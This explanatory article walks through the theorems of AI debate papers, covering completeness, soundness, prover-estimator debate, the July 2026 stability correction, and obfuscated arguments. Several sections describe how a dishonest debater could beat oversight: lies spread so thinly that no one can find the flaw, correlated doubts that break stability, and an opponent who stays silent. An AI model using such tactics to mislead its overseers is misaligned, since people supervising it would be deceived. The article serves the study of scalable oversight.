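# How to read the theorems in AI debate papers: completeness, soundness and error bounds, and how they are misread

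## What a debate theorem states

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, ultimately a person, decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a training method in which the debaters learn by playing against each other, each trying to raise its chance of winning. Their proposal rests on a claim they call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

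The same paper contains a theorem, and other researchers have since proved more. All these theorems use the language of computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The mathematical question is older than the name "debate". According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Chandra and colleagues asked in 1981, in different terminology, what a fast verifier can settle by listening to two parties with unlimited computing power.

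### Problems, provers and verifiers

A debate theorem is about a problem, meaning an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of the same form. Complexity theorists write a problem as the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. A standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is PRIMES, the set of prime numbers. "Is 13 prime?" becomes "Is 13 in the set?". Papers encode the inputs as strings of zeros and ones and call the set a language, usually L, so "x ∈ L" means that the correct answer on input x is yes. The claim under debate has this form. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, let L stand for any class of yes-or-no problems that people can describe in ordinary language, including those whose answers depend on human judgement.

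A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, the length of the input. For a number, n is its count of binary digits. When n = 60, n³ is 216,000, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion, so a test that takes 2ⁿ steps would, for practical purposes, never finish. Checking whether a number is prime by trying every smaller number as a divisor can take about 2ⁿ steps. In 2004, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a primality test that runs in polynomial time.

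Three classes of problem matter for what follows:

- P contains the problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve unaided.
- NP contains the problems in which every yes has a short piece of evidence, a witness, that a polynomial-time procedure can check. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, and ask whether any setting of them makes it true. Finding such a setting may mean trying 2ⁿ of them, but checking one is quick.
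- PSPACE contains the problems that a procedure can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, with no such limit on time. The procedure can wipe its memory and use it again, so it can run for exponentially many steps. It can count the primes below 2ⁿ, for instance, by going through the numbers one at a time and keeping a tally.

Each class contains the one before it. Nobody has proved that any of the three is larger than another, not even that PSPACE is larger than P, though most complexity theorists expect it. When a paper describes debate as extending what a judge can decide from P to PSPACE, the theorem about debate may be proved, but how much debate adds to the judge's power still depends on a conjecture.

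An interactive proof is a conversation between a verifier, which is a limited procedure that follows the rules, and a prover, which is powerful and may lie. The verifier may toss coins to choose its questions, and at the end it accepts or rejects. NP is the simplest case, with one message from the prover and no coins. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the usual definition. Completeness means that for every true claim (x in L), some honest prover strategy makes the verifier accept, with certainty in this paper's version. Soundness means that for every false claim (x outside L), no prover, whatever its computing power, can make the verifier accept with more than a stated probability, called the soundness error.

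Debate adds a second prover, who argues for the opposite answer. In the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the two provers exchange messages over several rounds. Each message may depend on the input and on all messages from earlier rounds, and all parties can read the input and every message. The verifier then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The two promises change accordingly. If the claim is true, its defender can play the honest strategy that the protocol prescribes and win with at least a stated probability, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false, the opponent can play an honest strategy that keeps the probability of acceptance below a stated figure, whatever the defender does. The opponent therefore helps catch false claims, which the verifier must do alone in a single-prover proof.

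### The ladder from P to PSPACE

To find out how much the second prover adds, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that outputs one bit, then let the debaters say more and more to it.

With no debaters, H answers the question q directly and can solve the problems in P. "AI safety via debate" compares this to supervised learning, in which a model imitates answers that people can already produce.

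Next, one AI system proposes an answer x and H checks it. The correct verdict is yes when H accepts some x, written ∃x H(q, x). Problems of this form make up the class NP. The counterpart in training is reinforcement learning, where a person can tell whether a solution is good but could not have found it.

Debate adds an opponent to the proposal. Alice, who wants a yes, chooses x. Bob, who wants a no, sees x and chooses a reply y. Alice can win only if there is an x that the judge accepts for every y: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). The paper's example is a choice of holiday, where the judge can rank any two destinations but cannot survey them all. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins. Alice can therefore win only by naming the best destination on the whole list, even though the judge compares just two.

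A debate often needs more than one reply. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob then mentions an expedited service that takes two weeks. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. Debates with a fixed number of turns correspond to one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE.

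### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper covers that last level. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the correct answer. Optimal play means that each debater uses a strategy that does as well as possible against the opponent's best reply.

The proof takes two sentences. A textbook result, which Irving and colleagues take from Sipser's 2013 introduction to the theory of computation, supplies for every problem L in PSPACE a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of turns such that q is in L exactly when

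∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

is true. Let Alice choose the values that follow a "there is" and Bob those that follow a "for all", and the formula becomes a debate with H as its judge.

A formula with three variables shows how the debate works. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and the claim is that there is an x such that for all y there is a z with "x or y is 1, and z differs from y". Alice sets x = 1, which satisfies the first condition. Bob picks y, and Alice picks the opposite value for z. She wins whatever Bob does, so the claim is true. If "x or y is 1" is changed to "x and y are both 1", the claim is false, because Bob can set y = 0 and win whatever Alice chose. In either version, the judge checks only one of the eight ways to fill in the variables.

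Nearly all the difficulty is in the textbook result, and another debate in the same paper helps show why that result holds. A machine with limited memory may run for an exponential number of steps, far too many for a judge to follow. Alice describes the machine's state at the midpoint and end of the run. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice describes the state at the middle of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A run of 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, is reduced to one step after 40 halvings. According to the paper, this works only when the simulated process is deterministic.

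Theorem 1 states only that every problem in PSPACE has a debate. Its section heading, "DEBATE = PSPACE", also needs the converse, that debates of this kind solve nothing outside PSPACE. The converse is easy to prove. A machine can work through every possible debate one branch at a time, storing only the current branch, and each branch has polynomial length, so polynomial memory is enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, treat the equality as established for debates of polynomial length with polynomial-time verifiers. They also state explicitly what the 2018 proof leaves implicit, that when the verifier tosses no coins, exactly one of the two debaters can force a win on any given input, and a protocol is correct if that debater is always the one defending the correct answer.

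### Counting the primes below 16

The 2018 paper gives counting primes as an example of a problem that debate makes tractable for the judge. Testing whether one number is prime is fast, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits. The yes-or-no version of the problem has two inputs, a limit and a count, and the answer is yes if there are exactly that many primes below the limit.

Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and how many are in its lower half. Subtracting gives her count for the upper half. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and they continue until one number is left. Alice's count for that number must be 1 (prime) or 0 (not prime). The verifier checks whether the number is prime. Alice wins if her count is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

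There are six primes below 16. Four are below 8 (2, 3, 5 and 7) and two are between 8 and 15 (11 and 13). Alice plays well, so she states these counts. Bob then has no winning move, so the choices in this table are as good for him as any others (arithmetic).

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its two halves | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15, six primes | 0 to 7: four; 8 to 15: two | 8 to 15 |
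| 8 to 15, two primes | 8 to 11: one; 12 to 15: one | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15, one prime | 12 and 13: one; 14 and 15: none | 12 and 13 |
| 12 and 13, one prime | 12: none; 13: one | 13 |

The verifier tests 13 and finds that it is prime, so Alice wins. Bob could have steered the debate to any of the sixteen numbers, and Alice's count would have been right at each of them.

Halving gives Bob a chance to expose a false total. Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is too. The same holds whenever a false count is split. If Bob always picks a false half, he reaches a single number that Alice has wrong, but she may not be caught if he picks a half whose count is correct.

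Bob makes four choices for 16 numbers and 60 choices for all the numbers of up to 60 bits, and in both cases the verifier tests only one number at the end. Alice has much more work to do because she has to know the count, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps for numbers of up to n bits. Theorem 1 does not limit how much computation the debaters do.

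### The parts to find in any debate theorem

Theorem 1 specifies which claims it covers, who the players are, how likely the correct side is to win, who judges, and what resources the debate requires. Later theorems specify these differently, often in a definition several pages earlier, so readers have to look for each one.

Theorem 1 covers every input of every problem in PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower class of problems, those that a debater can break into subclaims without making the conclusion too sensitive to errors in a few of them. Its guarantee holds for every claim in that class. The paper contrasts this with prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol in which one side splits a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. The soundness of that protocol holds only on average over a distribution of inputs.

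Theorem 1 assumes two debaters with unlimited computing power who both play optimally. The 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits the honest debater's running time but not the dishonest debater's. Theorem 1 includes no probabilities because nothing in its game is random and the right side wins every time. The 2023 definition requires the probability of accepting a true claim to be at least some number above one half, and the probability of accepting a false claim to be at most some number below one half.

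The judge in Theorem 1 is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues say their complexity arguments "are analogies only", and human judges appear elsewhere in the paper. The later papers model human judgement mathematically as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

Papers are most likely to use the same word for different quantities when they describe the resources a debate uses. Theorem 1 limits the judge's running time and the number of turns. "Doubly-efficient" in the 2023 title refers to the running times of the honest debater and the verifier, and that paper also counts the verifier's questions to the oracle. "Efficient with your time" in the 2026 title refers to the number of bits the verifier reads, and that paper gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

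## Telling completeness from soundness

A judge who accepts every claim without listening to the debate has perfect completeness, because a debater who defends a true claim always wins. A debater who defends a false claim always wins too, so the soundness error is 1, the worst possible value. The statement "an honest debater with a true claim can win" can therefore be true even when liars win just as often.

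A judge who rejects everything has a soundness error of 0 but never accepts a true claim. A judge who ignores the debate and accepts with probability 0.7 has completeness 0.7 and soundness error 0.7. The verdict is informative only if the judge accepts true claims more often than false ones, so a useful theorem needs a lower bound on completeness that is higher than its upper bound on soundness error.

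The surest way to tell completeness from soundness is to write each one out with its quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is", in the paper's order. Changing the order can change the meaning. In rock-paper-scissors, for every move there is a reply that beats it, but there is no single reply that beats every move.

### One prover

In the single-prover definition that Chen and colleagues use, completeness begins "for every true claim, there is a prover strategy", and soundness begins "for every false claim and every prover strategy". Completeness means that a prover with a true claim has a strategy for getting the verifier to accept it. If that prover plays badly, the worst outcome is that the verifier rejects a true claim. Soundness covers every prover strategy, so it does not depend on anyone playing well.

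A reader should still check what comes after "every", because papers often narrow it. The soundness of an interactive argument, unlike that of an interactive proof, holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues give protocols of both kinds for computations that still come out right when a small share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the computation queries the oracle in d successive layers, the verifier needs roughly d/ε oracle queries in their proof system and roughly 1/ε in their argument system. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that works out to 1,000 queries versus 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the argument system has no soundness guarantee against a prover with unlimited computing time.

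Soundness can also cover a narrower range of claims. One of their building blocks is an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string. Soundness requires it to reject only strings that differ from every correct string in at least a fraction ε of their positions. With 1,000 positions and ε = 0.01, that threshold is 10 positions, so the verifier could always accept a string with three wrong positions without violating soundness.

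Completeness and soundness can also cover different inputs within one theorem. Chen and colleagues mention the "self-proving models" proposed by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum. These have soundness in the standard sense, for every input, but completeness only over a distribution of inputs.

### Two provers, one of them honest

Definition 4.1 in the doubly-efficient debate paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts from three programs: A for Alice, who argues for yes, B for Bob, who argues for no, and V for the verifier. A and B are the honest strategies. The protocol decides a problem L with completeness c and soundness error s if two conditions hold:

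- Completeness: for every x in L and every strategy B′ that Bob might use, V accepts with probability at least c when Alice plays A.
- Soundness: for every x outside L and every strategy A′ that Alice might use, V accepts with probability at most s when Bob plays B.

In the second line Alice can do whatever she likes, but Bob has to play B.

Soundness depends on Bob in the paper's simplest protocol. Alice claims that a program outputs 1 after T steps. She writes down a complete record of the run, Bob names one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If the program really outputs 0, any record that ends in 1 contains a wrong step. Bob's honest strategy is to find it, so s = 0.

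Suppose the record has a million steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and Bob names a step at random. The verifier accepts the false claim with probability 0.999999. If Bob deliberately names a correct step, the verifier always accepts. Neither case contradicts the theorem, which covers only debates where Bob plays B when the claim is false. This matters because Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to trust Alice's output after training as long as Bob does not point out a flaw. Under that rule, a Bob who says nothing has the same effect as a Bob who has checked everything and found no flaw.

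Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, call the honesty of one prover a "strong assumption". They also give a construction that shows how soundness in a debate protocol depends on Bob. A new verifier runs both the original verifier and the honest Bob's program internally, leaving Alice as the only prover. The soundness error stays the same, but the guarantee no longer needs any assumption about an opponent, because the verifier plays Bob's part itself.

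The new verifier, however, has to ask the oracle all of Bob's questions as well as its own. If the old verifier asked one question and Bob a million, the new one asks 1,000,001. A supervisor who could ask that many would not need a second debater. Debate lets the verifier ask few questions because another person or model does Bob's work, and its soundness depends on that person or model doing it properly.

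### An estimator for every prover

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover, who supplies the answer and the subclaims, and Bob is the estimator, who supplies the probabilities. The debate ends with a payoff to Alice instead of a verdict of accept or reject, so both halves of the theorem are about how much she earns. Theorem 6.1 in the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* comes down to this:

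- Completeness: if the argument meets two conditions on most inputs, there is a strategy for Alice such that, for every strategy of Bob's, her expected payoff on most inputs reaches a stated threshold.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff at or below the threshold multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term.

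In the second line, Alice is chosen before Bob, so each Alice may need a different Bob. This differs from Definition 4.1, where one Bob, chosen in advance, works against every Alice.

The proof uses this freedom by constructing Bob from Alice's strategy, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. The construction improves Bob's probabilities in small steps, comparing them with the true answers at each step. According to the paper, nobody could run this procedure, because finding the true answers would take exponential computation. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only somewhat more computation than Alice.

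| Form | Completeness | Soundness | Whom soundness relies on, besides the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prover proof | For every true claim, there is a prover who convinces the verifier | For every false claim and every prover, acceptance is unlikely | Nobody |
| Doubly-efficient debate | There is one honest Alice who, for every true claim and every Bob, probably wins | There is one honest Bob who, for every false claim and every Alice, probably wins | The honest Bob |
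| Prover-estimator debate | Under two conditions, there is an Alice who, for every Bob, reaches the threshold on most inputs | For every Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff according to her accuracy | A Bob suited to that Alice |

If Alice lies and Bob plays a strategy other than the one in the soundness half, the theorems in the last two rows guarantee nothing. Two dishonest debaters could produce any verdict or payoff that the rules allow.

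### Why the two halves are easy to confuse

In a debate that fits Definition 4.1, negating the question swaps completeness and soundness. If "Is this contract free of loopholes?" becomes "Does this contract contain a loophole?", the debater who argued for no now argues for yes, and the verifier's output flips. The soundness of the first debate is therefore the completeness of the second. If the first has completeness 0.9 and soundness error 0.2, the second has completeness 0.8 (1 − 0.2) and soundness error 0.1 (1 − 0.9). The main theorem for uncertain human judgement in the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has completeness 3/5 and soundness error 2/5, so the swap leaves both values unchanged.

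This symmetry lets them state both halves in one sentence: whatever the dishonest debater does, the honest debater wins with higher probability. The sentence is accurate because "the honest debater" is Alice when the claim is true and Bob when it is false. A reader who assumes the honest debater is always the one making the claim will take it as completeness alone. A reader can also forget that the sentence assumes one debater is honest, and conclude that a dishonest debater loses to any opponent.

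This swap is impossible with a single prover, because there is no opposing prover to take over its role. For example, a prover can show in one message that some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true, but exchanging roles does not turn that message into a proof that no setting does.

Prover-estimator debate is asymmetric in another way. Alice chooses which answer to defend, so negating the question changes her answer from yes to no but not her role. Completeness applies when Alice's answers are correct, whether yes or no, while soundness applies however accurate she is. The two properties therefore have different conditions, and an argument can fail the conditions for one while the other still holds.

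### The rules of prover-estimator debate

All parties know the question and a rule for combining the answers to subclaims into an answer to the claim they support. They also know a number ρ, which measures how sensitive that rule may be to errors. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The protocol draws a random yes or no using Bob's probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she receives an initial reward.
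3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She then lists the subclaims that support her answer to it.
4. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
5. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution and applies the rule to it. If the result is above Bob's earlier probability for the claim and Alice had said "too low", she gains the difference. If she had said "too high", she loses it. The reverse holds if the result is below, and "about right" earns nothing.
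6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it is whatever his distribution implies. The debate goes back to step 3.
7. When the current claim is small enough for a person to judge, human judgement settles it. Alice gains or loses the difference between that answer and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

The debate is zero-sum, and the rewards become ρ times larger with each round. Alice chooses where the debate goes next, whereas in the debate about counting primes Bob chose which half of the range to challenge. Bob only has to express reasonable doubt, without finding a flaw. This is how the protocol deals with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments that both debaters know are flawed, though neither can feasibly locate the flaw.

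In a worked example of the rewards, the question is whether most of three drug trials are sound, and all three are. Alice says yes. There is one round of subclaims, one for each trial, and ρ is 1.5. The initial reward is 1/1.5² (0.444), and later rewards are weighted by 1/1.5 (0.667) in the first round and by 1 in the final round. If Bob gives correct probabilities throughout, Alice earns 0.444.

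Suppose Bob instead says the probability of yes is 0.2. Alice's expected initial reward falls by 0.8 × 0.444, or 0.356, and Bob gains that amount. Alice says his figure is too low and lists the three trials. If Bob now tells the truth about them, the rule gives yes, which counts as 1 and is 0.8 above his earlier figure, so Alice gains 0.8 × 0.667, or 0.533.

Bob can also stay consistent with his earlier claim. With probability 0.8, his distribution marks two of the three trials, picked at random, as unsound. The chance that most trials are sound is then 0.2, as he said before, so Alice gains nothing in this round. But his distribution now gives each trial only a 0.467 chance of being sound. Alice picks one, the human judge finds that it is sound, and she gains 0.533. In both cases Bob has given up 0.533 to gain 0.356, so he would have done better to be accurate from the start.

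The completeness proof applies the same reasoning to any number of rounds. A false probability from Bob leads either to an inconsistency between rounds or to a clash with human judgement at the end. The later rewards are large enough to outweigh anything he won earlier.

### Stability and the price of leaving it out

Bob was caught in that example because a majority vote tolerates some error, so he had to be badly wrong about the individual trials to make the conclusion look doubtful. Stability generalizes this property. In the July 2026 version, a step of an argument is ρ-stable if the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ times ε whenever the probability of an error in each subclaim is at most ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

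The paper's example is the question of whether a majority of studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. With 60 studies, 40 of them favourable, the majority disappears if ten of the 40 are flawed. Bob can guarantee this by marking ten of the 40, chosen at random, as flawed, and each favourable study then has only a 1/4 probability of being flawed. An error of 1/4 in the subclaims therefore becomes an error of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

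A proof with 40 steps, each of them essential, is far more delicate. If Bob marks one step at random as wrong, each step has a 1/40 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1 ÷ (1/40) = 40.

An honest prover can miss out on the guaranteed payoff when her argument is more delicate than the ρ in the rules allows. For example, with ρ still at 1.5 and one round of subclaims, Alice might defend a true conclusion with a correct argument of 100 essential steps. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0, then gives a distribution in which exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong. This distribution agrees with his earlier figure, so Alice earns nothing from it. Whichever step she then picks, Bob's probability for it is 0.99 and the human judge says it is correct, so she gains 0.01 instead of 0.444, despite telling the truth throughout. Setting ρ to 100 would restore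 the guarantee, but the guaranteed payoff would be only 0.0001 (arithmetic).

Soundness does not require stability. To collect a reward, Alice has to predict whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low. The Bob in the soundness proof gives probabilities that Alice, on average, cannot tell from the truth. This works no matter how sensitive the conclusion is to its subclaims, and Bob does not need to know which subclaims are true. The paper describes stability as a requirement for "usefulness, not safety" because instability can make a true argument fail but does not help a false one.

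Completeness has a second condition, which the paper calls provability. At least one strategy available to Alice must answer the original question and every subclaim correctly. If provability fails on at most 5% of inputs and stability fails on at most another 5%, completeness covers at least 90% of inputs.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a developer might one day make for the safety of an AI system. The argument relies on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. In its simpler account of instability, the protocol "will simply return no answer" where stability fails, so instability does not lead to false outputs.

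The published rules contain no such option. Alice always answers yes or no, and her payoff drops instead. A developer could notice the drop in her average payoff over many questions and decide not to trust her answers. This would have the effect that Buhl and colleagues describe, but the developer has to do it because the rules don't. The drop also affects training. In the 100-step example, Alice earned almost nothing for a correct answer, so training would give her little reason to prefer it.

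Buhl and colleagues say that the protocol is not very useful if stability fails for a large fraction of the relevant questions. Nobody has yet worked out how large that fraction is. The July 2026 paper suggests that arguments from many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law, will often be stable, but that mathematical proofs may not be. It concludes that the protocol cannot judge some problems accurately even when both debaters know the answer.

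Safety does not depend on stability, with one exception. An argument that is too delicate can become stable if Alice supports each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and the protocol takes a vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check.

### The correction of July 2026

The first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is dated 16 June 2025. A footnote in the July 2026 version reports that the earlier text's definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed marginal ones, and that the main theorem was wrong.

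The marginal probability that a study is flawed doesn't depend on knowing whether the other studies are flawed, while the conditional probability takes that information into account. The example of the 60 studies shows how much the two can differ if Bob can give each of the 40 favourable ones at most a 10% chance of being flawed.

If the limit applies to conditional probabilities, it holds whatever Bob's distribution has already marked as flawed, and the chance that ten or more favourable studies are flawed is at most about 0.5%. If the limit applies only to marginal probabilities, Bob's distribution can, with probability 0.4, mark ten randomly chosen favourable studies as flawed, and otherwise mark none. Each favourable study still has a 10% chance of being flawed, but the majority disappears with probability 0.4.

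The protocol lets Bob choose the second kind of distribution. When Alice picks a subclaim, only its marginal probability goes forward to the next round, so she cannot penalise him for correlating his doubts about different studies. An argument could therefore pass a test based on conditional probabilities and still leave an honest Alice short of her threshold. The corrected definition prevents this by limiting the effect of every distribution with small marginal errors, including correlated ones.

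Anyone who cites the theorem should therefore say which version they mean, and use the corrected one. The abstract doesn't show which version a reader has, because it describes the result the same way in both, including the phrase "under certain stability assumptions". An example called stable under the 2025 definition needs checking again, because the corrected condition can be much harder to meet. Although stability appears only in the completeness half of the current theorem, the soundness half should also be quoted from the current version, which has a corrected statement with its own proof.

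Other parts of the 2025 text have also changed. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, whose author says they do not work on debate protocols, examines a majority-vote construction that appears as Theorem 8.3 in the 2025 text. The July 2026 version omits that theorem. Its introduction still describes the voting technique and refers to a Definition 8.1 for the independence condition, but Section 8 no longer has a definition with that number. A reader following an older citation to the theorem or the definition will need the 2025 text, and the theorem may not hold under the new definition of stability.

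Buhl and colleagues published their safety case sketch in May 2025, before either version. They expected the structure of their argument to carry over to other debate protocols, so the correction does not by itself defeat it. But to establish that the computation is stable, a developer would now have to show that small marginal errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion, even if those errors are correlated in the way that most helps a dishonest estimator.

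## Finding out who must play well

In the prime-counting debate, whether Bob exposes a false total depends on which half he names at each split. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, one too many. Her best plan is to put the whole error in one half at every split and count the other half correctly. A Bob who knows the true counts names the false half four times in a row and wins. A Bob who picks halves by tossing a coin must also name the false half all four times, because once he names a correct half, Alice can be honest from then on and win. His chance of catching her is 1/16. For the numbers below 2²⁰, he must name the false half 20 times, and his chance is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

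Theorem 1 is about optimal play, so it doesn't cover the coin-tossing Bob or a Bob who plays well but makes occasional mistakes. If he names the false half 99% of the time, independently at each split, he catches Alice in 82% of debates with 20 splits (0.99^20) and 55% of debates with 60 (0.99^60). If he is right 90% of the time, those figures fall to 12% (0.9^20) and 0.2% (0.9^60).

Every debate theorem requires something of a player. The requirement may appear as the word "optimal", a strategy that the definition lists next to the verifier, or a "there is" in front of a strategy. Once readers have found it, they can ask what that player must be able to compute, and how much of the guarantee still holds if the player doesn't meet the requirement.

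### What each theorem asks of its players

| Result | What it requires of the honest side | What it allows the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 (2018) | Optimal play, with unlimited computing power | Any strategy, with unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | A prescribed strategy that runs in polynomial time | Any strategy, with unlimited computing power |
| Prover-estimator debate, completeness | An Alice who can answer the question and every subclaim correctly | A Bob of any size |
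| Prover-estimator debate, soundness | A Bob suited to Alice, with more computation than she has | Any Alice from a fixed set, such as all models of a given size |

To play optimally in the prime debate, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, which is as hard as Alice's own task. Theorem 1 and its proof do not establish whether real debaters would ever play like this. For that, Irving and colleagues rely on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, they could hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. They could also hope that self-play training finds an approximate equilibrium and stays near it. But they also describe how training could become unstable if the debaters learn to be honest, forget how to defend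 against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy that appears.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a version of the central claim for computations that break down into steps people can judge. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which presents their results, states this condition. Alice writes out the full record of the computation and Bob checks every step, which is laborious but requires no insight. For a record of T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps of computation. Ignoring constants, that works out to about 20 million steps for a record of a million. Unlimited computing power does not help a liar, because her record still contains a wrong step and Bob checks every step.

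This proof also makes a less obvious demand on the honest debater, who has to know what the human judge would say. In the proof, both provers can query an oracle that stands for human judgement. In practice a model has to predict those judgements, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate predictions may attribute too much power to these systems. Suppose each of the million steps calls for a judgement, one step is wrong, and Bob mispredicts the human verdict on 0.01% of the correct steps. About 100 correct steps then look wrong to him, as does the real error. He is allowed to name only one step, so if he can't rank them, his chance of naming the real error is about 1%. A debater who is right about 99.99% of the steps can therefore still lose nearly every debate.

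In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs more computation than Alice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes the difference as slight. The theorem's bound on the size of Bob's strategy, counted in steps that may each consult Alice's strategy, grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round.

That factor works out to 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so the paper treats q as a small constant. "Slightly more" is a fair description when arguments branch into two or three subclaims, but not ten.

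### Cheaters with and without limits

A soundness theorem may also cover only some cheating provers. The proof systems of Chen and colleagues have statistical soundness, which holds against any cheating prover, while their argument systems have computational soundness, which holds only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. Statistical soundness is the stronger guarantee, though a machine learning reader could take "statistical" to mean that it holds on average over some data.

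Computational soundness usually comes from cryptography. Hash trees, one of the tools in Chen and colleagues' paper, let a prover commit to a long string by sending a short fingerprint of it. There are more strings than fingerprints, so some strings must share a fingerprint. A prover who found two such strings could commit to both at once and answer each of the verifier's questions from whichever string helped it cheat. For a well-designed 256-bit fingerprint, the best general search for such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which no real machine can make. A prover with unlimited time could make them, so the guarantee can cover only provers with limited computing power.

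Computational soundness may be strong enough for AI safety, because real AI models also have limited computing power. But it depends on a conjecture that some problem is hard, so readers need to know which problem.

In prover-estimator debate, the limit on Alice is relative to Bob. The theorem doesn't assume that any particular problem is hard, but a developer who replaces Alice with a larger model can't rely on the old Bob.

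### When neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge, and the result may be far too long. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument would have a million steps. Recursive debate is meant to avoid writing them all. Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in total. But Bob has to know which of the 1,000 steps is wrong before anyone has expanded it.

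Obfuscated arguments rely on this. In the standard example, you can know that a number has prime factors smaller than itself without knowing what they are. If an odd number p is prime, then dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, works quickly on numbers with thousands of digits, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring such numbers on an ordinary computer.

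Let x be the product of two large secret primes, and let Alice claim that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and says of each that it contains no factor of x. At most two of these statements are false. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one is false, but he can't tell which. If he picks an interval at random, she divides it into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After two random picks, the chance that his interval contains a factor is at most two in a million.

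Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but lying takes her little computation because she only has to keep saying "no factor here". Bob would have to factor x to refute her, which is harder. Theorem 1 is still true, because a Bob with unlimited computing power would factor x and win.

Changing the rules to let Bob win by saying "one of these steps is wrong, but I can't tell which" would not help, because he could say the same of an honest argument. This particular lie would not fool a sensible verifier, who could run the primality test without any debaters, but the example still proves that such arguments exist. How often they arise is an empirical question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that they emerged without prompting in earlier experiments, and suggests that debaters may tend towards them in some settings.

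A commenter under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful. The error in an obfuscated argument has to be spread thinly over many steps, and we may be able to recognise when that is possible. The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common, for instance whenever the task is to find the best of something and more work would turn up a better answer. In those cases Bob can win if he gets more resources than Alice. Factoring is worse because almost no partial progress is possible.

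The post itself proposes a way for Bob to expose a bluff. He multiplies two primes he chose and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she pretends to know it too. This works only if Bob can make up solved problems that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones.

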